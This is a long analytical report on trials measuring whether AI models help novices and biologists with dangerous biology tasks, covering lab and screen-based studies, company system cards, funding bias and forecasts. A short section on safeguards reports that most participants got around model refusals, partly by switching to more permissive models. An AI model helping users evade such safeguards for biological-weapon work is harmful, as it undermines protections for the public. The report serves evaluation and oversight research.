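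Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. On their account, a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think that only the hardest skills are a serious barrier and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the others.

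The trial supports part of this, since most people in both arms learned to pipette accurately within a few days without instruction. Jia and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual bioengineering competition, but most of those people had teachers, laboratories and colleagues. The trial's participants had a laboratory but no teachers. After 156 hours, fewer than one in five had succeeded at molecular cloning or virus production, perhaps because basic skills are hard to combine even when each is easy to learn.

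### Weak use of the models

Another explanation is that the models could have helped more if the participants had known how to use them. People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although their training had covered image analysis. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models and would have missed anyone who sent images only to Claude.

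Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to check. They should have done better if poor use of the models were the main problem. People who used the models one standard deviation more had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. Previous experience with AI made no clear difference either.

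This is weak evidence against the idea that more use means more help, because the intervals are wide enough to include a strong benefit from heavy use. Participants chose how much to use AI, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions than those who were doing well, which would hide a benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality, since a participant can send hundreds of prompts without including the information needed for a useful answer.

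METR thinks trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because many people are slow to learn how to get the most from a new model and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Wrong advice and the November 2026 reanalysis

The remaining explanation is that the models were often wrong. In their original paper, Hong and colleagues noted that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. People in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than people in the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

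The paper did not show how many participants these mistakes had stopped. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials for molecular cloning, 56 requested the correct ones, and only 12 succeeded. By that count, nearly everyone who tried had solved the part of the problem that a chatbot could help with, and about four in five of them then failed at the bench. Some readers took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the real barrier, while others thought the models had not been good enough.

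In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that the original count was too lenient. Many participants had requested several options at once, and the original paper counted their choice as correct if the right combination was among them, even if they then used a wrong one. The reanalysis counted what each participant used in their last attempt.

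| Molecular cloning, AI arm | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose a correct combination | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Thirty-one of the 60 people therefore began their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Choosing the combination and the method takes no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues studied this step because they expected that models could answer correctly if given enough context. The success rate in molecular cloning was low partly because people lacked explicit knowledge that a chatbot is supposed to provide.

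If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, roughly 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. Twenty-five is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more capable at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same reservation when they say the success rate for the practical work could be "as high as" 41%.

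The reanalysis weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan (59%) still failed. The counts come from a single task and only from the AI arm, so they don't show whether people without AI planned any better. The control arm succeeded slightly more often, so there is no sign that AI gave its users an advantage.

SecureBio and RAND are only partly independent of the trial. Staff from both had helped design and run it, and SecureBio had published Jia and colleagues' argument against the tacit-knowledge barrier nine days earlier. But the main finding comes from comparing notebooks with a known correct answer, which leaves little room for the analysts' preferences to affect it.

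### The same questions put to newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026. These no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most in the trial, and they handled poorly written prompts much better. The mid-2025 models had been far more sensitive to how participants phrased their questions, so some of their wrong advice came from poor prompting. Beginners now need less skill to get good help, which makes the 2025 trial a poorer guide to how much current models help them.

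The tests support Rodriguez and colleagues' view that a new trial could find more uplift, but they don't measure uplift, because they score advice that nobody carried out. Novices with AI made large gains in 2026 on biology tasks done entirely on a screen, but the wet-lab participants also had to carry out a correct plan by hand. Better advice would remove the mistakes that ruled out success for 31 people in molecular cloning. It would help the 17 who failed with a workable plan only if the models could also tell them what had gone wrong at the bench.

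## Novices with AI on screen-based biology tasks, 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) appeared eight days after the wet-lab trial and covered biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In this study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI companies.

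### Two groups and eight task sets

The first group was ten people without a science background, including graduates in English, film and communications, although one was studying computer science. They answered written questions over two months. The second group was 47 people with a background in science or engineering who could program in Python. They worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each. Both groups counted as novices because they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

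| Task set | Type | Group | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all correct answers | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select all correct answers | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all correct answers | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Select one answer | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 28 |
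| Humanity's Last Exam | Short questions | Non-science | 4 hours | 18 |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | Non-science | 6 hours | 20 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | Science | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | Design problem in six parts | Science | 13 hours | 1 |

People in the AI arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also use Google's Deep Research tool to produce long reports based on web searches. People in the control arm could use the internet, with AI summaries in search results turned off.

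### Who used AI on which task

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 people in the science group to one of two arms. The ten people in the non-science group alternated between doing a task with AI and doing one without it. *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, a commentary on this study and the wet-lab trial, calls both randomized controlled trials, but only the coding and design part of this study was one. Zhang and colleagues' paper mentions no pre-registration.

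As in the trials with experienced software developers, each person worked both with and without AI, which reduces the effect of differences in ability but lets habits carry over from one task to the next. Uneven effort is a more worrying source of bias. Participants could stop once they thought they were no longer making progress, and most of those answering the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they knew they would have AI for the next one. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect people giving up sooner without AI, though this is unlikely to account for most of it.

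### Who paid

Neither the paper nor the summary by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, names a funder. Scale AI employed both lead authors, and the paper acknowledges the work of the company's red team, so the company probably paid for much of the study.

Philanthropy may have helped fund SecureBio's share of the work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000 for testing a group of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and lists another $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general support. Neither grant is specifically for the novice study, though general support can pay for staff time on any project. In *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio also reports grants from the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum and income from licensing its tests to AI companies.

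None of the companies whose models were tested ran the study, but both organisations behind it do business with AI companies. SecureBio also built five of the eight task sets, so it has an interest in showing that those sets measure something important.

### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues give an interval for the odds ratio, not the risk ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying these by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The risk ratio is therefore about 3.5, somewhat smaller than the headline figure. Converting the interval's limits the same way gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3.

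The ratio is also large because the control arm did so badly. It averaged 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 27.7% for the AI arm. Participants had to judge every statement in a question correctly to score. Someone guessing at five true-or-false statements would get them all right 3% of the time, so the novices without AI did little better than guessing. One of them said the available sources were far too complex to understand. The AI arm also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, so the strict marking didn't create the difference.

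Only ten people answered the written questions, which make up six of the eight task sets. Their hundreds of answers are much weaker evidence about novices in general than about those ten people, and it is unclear from the paper whether its interval accounts for this. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the AI arm scored higher on seven of the eight task sets, including the coding tasks, which different people completed.

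The exception was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour problem. The control arm averaged 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the key paper and had up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

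### Better than experts, worse than the models

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

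The comparison favours the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and worked alone without AI, while novices had up to 90 minutes. Experts given the same time, or allowed to consult one another, might have done better. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, because the control arm had it too. The result is also limited to answering questions, and an expert virologist can do a great deal that these questions don't cover.

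The models often did even better when they answered the questions alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test they scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench they scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices using AI.

A novice who had pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would therefore have scored higher than the participants did. Novices can lose points by asking a vaguer question than the original, or by rejecting a correct answer after misreading a website. They also don't know which model is best. If three models would score 50%, 35% and 30%, a novice who picks one at random for each question and copies its answer will average 38%, 12 points below the best model. This probably explains part of the gap. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored almost the same as the average model (41.3% and 41.1%). One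 participant described two models contradicting each other on a question, and had to do outside research to decide between them.

As a guide to risk, a model's own score overstates how much a typical novice gets out of it, while the novices' scores understate how much the same models could help someone who had learned when to trust them. Knowing when to trust a model is part of eliciting good work from it, and may take only practice to learn.

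On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because 27.8% of 18 questions is only five correct answers, and some participants found the questions posted in full online.

### Safeguards

The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues got this figure by having a language model label the participants' notes, and they counted anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as not having had one. The labels look unreliable, because the same process found model refusals in the notes of 22% of the control group, who weren't using models.

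Participants could also switch models whenever one refused. In later tests by SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but only 11% of participants in the novice study used that model. The finding is better evidence about the most permissive models available than about safeguards in general.

### Why the laboratory result was so different

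The wet-lab trial had a null result on its primary outcome and a pooled risk ratio of 1.42. The gap between that ratio and the other study's 3.5 probably reflects a real difference in effect. The trial's estimates were imprecise, but if both studies were measuring the same effect, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time.

The choice of models doesn't explain why the laboratory participants got less help. Both studies relied mainly on the same generation of models, and the laboratory participants used theirs without safety classifiers, which should have given them more help.

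Differences between the participants may explain some of the difference in results. Half of the laboratory participants were studying biological sciences, so AI had less basic knowledge to supply. Some of Scale AI's participants had already worked on testing language models, and the ten who answered the written questions practised on dozens of them. The laboratory participants started with only brief AI training, although they then had weeks to practise.

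The tasks differed more. All eight task sets are benchmarks, and in many of the questions an expert has already done the hard part of asking for help by describing the experiment in the right technical terms and listing the possible answers. A novice can paste all of that into a chatbot, and most participants did ask the models for direct answers. In the laboratory, a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them. The reanalysis of the wet-lab trial found that the models of mid-2025 were sensitive to wording, so this difference alone could have deprived the laboratory participants of much of the benefit.

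The most obvious difference between the studies is that one marked answers and the other tested physical products. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from this that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That may be right, but physical difficulty alone would not eliminate the uplift. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 novices can work out a sound plan without AI and 175 can with it, and that one in five people with a sound plan can carry it out. Then only 10 would succeed without AI and 35 with it, which is still 3.5 times as many.

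In molecular cloning, the wet-lab task that depended most on planning, the data rule out an effect close to that size, since the interval for the risk ratio ends at 1.69. Either AI improved people's plans much less in the laboratory than it improved their answers on a screen, or people without AI planned better in the laboratory than the question scores would suggest. The second possibility deserves more attention than it has had. The laboratory's control arm had eight weeks to read, fail and try again, while the novices at their screens usually had 90 minutes. AI also gave no advantage on Long-Form Virology, the screen task with the most time and the best source material.

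### What follows from the two studies together

Models from mid-2025 helped novices answer many written biology questions that they would otherwise have got wrong, but brought no comparable gain in the laboratory. A company that finds a large uplift on written questions therefore can't assume a similar uplift in practical work, or treat the laboratory result as proof that its model gives novices no useful knowledge.

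The two studies don't establish that poor manual skill was what held the laboratory participants back, because many of them also had bad plans. Nor do the studies cover a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or a laboratory's robots carry it out, which *From Protocol to Pipette* describes as relevant to near-term risk. The novice's manual skill would matter much less then, but the plan would still have to be right.

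The models have improved since then. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of its content filters off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, outscoring every expert who had taken them. Novices who copied its answers would do far better than the AI arm did in 2025. It is harder to predict how much better real novices would do, because in 2025 they matched the average model on one of these tests but got only about half of the models' score on another.

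## Independently funded trials compared with trials run by AI companies

AI companies seldom test their own models on people, or at least seldom publish the results. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from AI, covers seven AI companies. It lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4. Anthropic's trials are therefore the main evidence of how a company measures the uplift from its own products.

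### Anthropic's biology trials in 2025

AI companies publish a document called a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic describes giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

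| Group | Average score | Ratio to control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out danger. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block some requests about biological weapons, and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic also chose the stricter safeguards because Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, and because the model scored 0.83 on one of two automated virology tasks, where Anthropic treated anything above 0.80 as a sign of danger.

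Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. The 38-point lead over the control arm supports this, since it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even in groups this small.

The ratio is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 if the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, or from about 1.4 to 4.4 if the ± figures are 95% limits. Both intervals include Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

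No group could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 75. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results in this area secret because they are sensitive, though it shares the full assessment with its outside testers.

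### Fewer control arms in 2026

Anthropic's later trials tested trained biologists instead of novices. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial", named after the risk level above the one Anthropic had applied to Opus 4. In a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a full laboratory procedure for making a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

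| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the control arm, which had only six people. Nobody wrote a complete procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average of under 1.8 failures notable, but the Mythos Preview group averaged far more.

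People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with only ten people in each group, the difference could also be chance. People with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical mistakes than people with Opus 4.6. That difference is only about twice as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, so it is weak evidence of how much more Mythos Preview helped.

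Other tests had no control arm. In one, ten biologists all used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and graders judged how much the model had helped. In June 2026, five teams of three rated their own uplift from Claude Mythos 5, mostly as moderate to high. These ratings deserve little weight, because METR's first developer trial showed how wrong such self-reports can be. Anthropic also states that Mythos 5 gave non-experts significant uplift on chemical tasks over an internet-only control arm, but it doesn't give the figures alongside that claim.

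Anthropic considered a crop-disease planning exercise the strongest sign that Mythos 5 could replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. A random ranking would put general biologists in the top two places 20% of the time. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.1, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

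Graders also estimated that the June plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. That is a 36-fold difference, assuming eight-hour days, but no team worked without AI, so the figure depends entirely on the graders' estimates.

Anthropic also writes in the September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. This sensibly saves effort, but it lets the company decide when a trial is worth running.

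### Studies by the UK government

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, and the institute tested this capability in a real laboratory (covered by the news site Transformer in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*).

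A fivefold ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and the second would matter far more to a government. The institute also reports from its internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without a control group's success rate, that isn't evidence that the AI helped, since people without Claude also did surprisingly well in Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory pilot.

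The institute also commissions work from others. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a human uplift study that RAND ran for the institute on how access to AI affects cyberattacks by people below expert level.

A government institute doesn't sell models, but it has an incentive to find threats, since threats justify its budget. It also relies on companies for early access to models. Anthropic describes its work with the institute as voluntary, so a company that disliked the institute's conclusions could stop cooperating. Outsiders can't check the studies that the institute keeps internal.

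### Anthropic's trial of coding skills

In January 2026 Anthropic published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which tested whether people learn less when AI helps them program. The result was awkward for companies that sell AI coding tools. Tamkin worked at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme.

Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used, and randomly assigned 26 to an AI arm and 26 to a control arm. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. The AI arm had a chatbot that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Afterwards, both arms took a 27-point quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin had pre-registered the trial and the quiz's marking scheme.

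Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% in the AI arm and 67% in the control arm. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by the averages. Its other statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably reduced how much people learned, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they remembered later.

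The AI arm finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have reduced the measured benefit, because four people in the control arm ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI arm did.

The pilots show how much such results depend on the design. In the first two, between a quarter and a third of the control arm used AI despite being told not to, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI arm was clearly faster. The control arm had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main trial. The hints made it a better test of learning Trio, but they also gave the control arm some of the help that a chatbot provides, and the AI arm was no longer clearly faster. Researchers who wanted to advertise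 AI's speed could have justified leaving the hints out.

The result was less damaging to Anthropic than it might look, partly because the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rather than Claude. How people used AI also seemed to matter. Seven participants who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who handed all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Still, the pattern let Anthropic recommend modes designed for learning, including one in its own coding product.

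### Who controlled what

The table compares two company-run trials, an independently funded trial and the 2025 wet-lab trial, which had mixed funding.

| | Anthropic's biology trials | Anthropic's coding trial | METR's first developer trial | 2025 wet-lab trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Anthropic | Anthropic's researchers | METR | Active Site, with advice from funders |
| Access to models | Its own models, safeguards removed | A rival's model | Tools on public sale | Three companies' models, safety classifiers off |
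| Pre-registration | None cited | Yes | None cited | Yes, with later changes |
| Assessment | Outside graders; blinding not described | Quiz with a pre-registered marking scheme | Developers reported their own times | Assessors did not know who had AI |
| Sample | 6 to 12 people per group | 26 people per arm | 16 people, 246 tasks | 153 people |
| Disclosure | Summary figures, some results withheld | Paper and annotated transcripts | Paper and data | Paper and analysis code |
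| Who could stop publication | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Advisory board, with two of ten seats held by funders |
| Timing | With the model's release | About 20 months after GPT-4o | About five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About nine months after Claude Opus 4 |

The company-run biology trials are the weakest on most criteria but by far the best on timing, because only they could affect how a company released the model it had tested. Funding source doesn't predict good practice very well, since the company-run coding trial was pre-registered and METR cited no registration for its independent one.

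### What selective publication does to a result

An AI company gains if its models look safe and its products look useful. It can promote either impression by choosing favourable tasks, using a weak comparison or selecting which results to publish, all without falsifying anything. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected to leave their studies unpublished.

Suppose a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the company runs one trial and publishes whatever it finds, a reassuring result should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 80%. Now suppose the company privately repeats the trial until it gets a reassuring result, up to three times. A safe model would pass 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and a dangerous one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the same published result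 should raise the reader's confidence only to 67%. With up to ten attempts, it should raise it only to 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

A reader who sees only a published trial can't tell whether the company ran one trial or ten, however careful the published one is. Pre-registration helps because it leaves a record of the trials a company started. This report has no evidence that any AI company has selectively published its trials.

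Small samples also favour a company that wants to show its model is safe, since a small trial will often miss a real effect. Anthropic partly guarded against this with Opus 4 by asking whether it could rule out danger, instead of whether the uplift was statistically significant. OpenAI's 2024 trial also found gains in accuracy, but OpenAI described them as too small to be conclusive.

AI companies have incentives to report alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at biology is also telling customers that the model is good at biology. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, so strict safeguards may help it commercially as well as cost it money.

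### What companies can do that outsiders can't

AI companies can test their models before release and without safeguards, while outside researchers need permission to do either. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, relies on their goodwill for access to models.

AI companies have also helped fund research that made AI look more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says that the AI Safety Fund, to which AI companies contribute, supported the Virology Capabilities Test. Models later outscored expert virologists on the test.

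Partnerships with companies can also produce unflattering findings. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at BCG data science tasks outside their normal work. OpenAI's economic research team helped to design the tasks, and one co-author worked there. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher than the control arm on the three tasks. But they did no better than the control arm on technical questions once they lost access to it, and they were worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve.

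That trial was pre-registered, but outsiders can't easily check it because only academics who sign an agreement can get the data. Of the 986 consultants, 487 submitted work. If people dropped out for different reasons in the two arms, the comparison could be biased, regardless of who funded the trial.

Unwelcome findings like these are more believable than convenient ones because the researchers had less reason to want them. But they don't show that a company publishes all its results, since it could release a mildly embarrassing study about learning to code and still withhold one showing that its newest model helps people make weapons.

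### Lessons from drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) found that studies sponsored by drug and device companies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality, such as how researchers randomized patients, didn't explain the difference. A trial can therefore do well on those measures and still favour its sponsor, for example because the sponsor chose to compare its product with a weak competitor.

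Turner and colleagues (2008) measured selective publication by comparing journal articles on antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. They left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded.

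These findings apply best to productivity trials. Like a drug company, a company selling a coding assistant wants to show a large benefit, and it can choose the task and the tools the control group can use. GitHub's trial of its own Copilot found a large time saving and METR's trial found a slowdown, but the tasks differed too much for the gap to measure sponsorship bias.

In trials of dangerous uses, an AI company that hopes to show its model is harmless benefits from a small trial, which is less likely to find a statistically significant effect. A drug company usually needs such an effect, so it has a reason to pay for a large trial. The AI company also benefits from weak elicitation, since participants who use a model badly will show little uplift. A reader who looks only for exaggerated effects, as in medicine, would miss both problems.

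Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the regulator had files on all of them. No public record lists every uplift trial that AI companies have started. The published trials are also too few, and cover too many different tasks, for anyone to calculate a figure like Cochrane's 27%.

### Funders who expect danger

Philanthropic funders can be biased too. A funder worried about biological weapons will pay to learn whether AI helps novices make a virus, but may not pay to learn whether it helps scientists make vaccines. Even if every trial it funds is accurate, together they could make AI look more threatening than useful.

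The wet-lab trial had a null result, and METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. If these funders had also biased the results, their trials should have found large effects. RAND, which reported a null result in 2024, had received large gifts on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, though no record links those gifts to the study.

Among the biology studies, the kind of task predicts the result better than the source of money does.

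| Study | Money and control | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Company | Written plan | Scores 2.5 times as high |
| AI Security Institute | Government | Written procedure | Almost 5 times as likely to be feasible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio | Mostly written questions | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
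| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | Company | Laboratory work | No uplift seen |
| Los Alamos pilot | Government, with access from OpenAI | Laboratory work | No clear difference |
| 2025 wet-lab trial | Mixed | Laboratory work | 0.8 times as likely to succeed, a null result |

The ratios measure different things, and the two pilots had at most ten people each. Still, a company, a government and a mixed group all found large gains on written tasks with recent models, and none found a clear gain in laboratory work. Anthropic's written trial was less reassuring than the government's laboratory pilot, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sponsorship were the main influence on the results.

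Researchers can also stand to gain from what follows a result. One lesson Active Site draws from its trial is that laboratory measurement needs to continue. The trial's low statistical power supports that conclusion, but Active Site would also be an obvious candidate to run the next trial.

### The wet-lab trial's mixed interests

The wet-lab trial received money from AI companies, through the Frontier Model Forum, and from Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics. A null result would suit the companies, while a large benefit from AI would make Sentinel Bio's cause look more urgent. These interests don't necessarily cancel out, but having both funders makes it harder for either to steer the trial without the other noticing.

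Random assignment and blinding gave a funder little opportunity to change the results once the trial began. The comparison between the arms therefore deserves about as much trust as it would if a foundation had paid for the whole trial.

The design deserves more scrutiny because the funders and the Forum's member companies had some input into it. The tasks proved so hard that a null result was likely even if AI helped. Active Site's mistaken pilot predictions are enough to explain this difficulty, although it suited the companies. Other design choices worked against the companies' interests, because the range of models, the lack of safety classifiers and the training in AI all made uplift easier to find.

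The advisory board's power over publication is harder to assess. The board approved publication of a null result, which was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. If the trial had found a large uplift, the board would have had a stronger security reason to delay or withhold the paper, and the companies represented on the board would have liked the result less. Nobody outside the board can know whether it would have approved that paper as readily.

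## How the results compared with forecasts and changed opinion

At the researchers' request, outsiders predicted the results of the wet-lab trial and METR's first developer trial before they were published. The wet-lab forecasters answered a second survey after learning the outcome, and their answers are the best evidence of how much either trial changed anyone's mind.

### What forecasters expected of the beginners

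In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median predictions that Parry and colleagues report for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks. It also shows the rates Active Site had assumed when it chose the sample size.

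| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the three groups kept the same order just over three quarters of the time.

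The virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they underestimated how hard laboratory work is for someone who has never done it. They expected many beginners to succeed without help from AI. Dividing their two median forecasts gives a risk ratio of only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample.

Chance could explain the forecast error for the control arm. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would still succeed about 9% of the time. But chance can't explain the error for the AI arm, because even if the true rate with AI were the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed only about 0.4% of the time.

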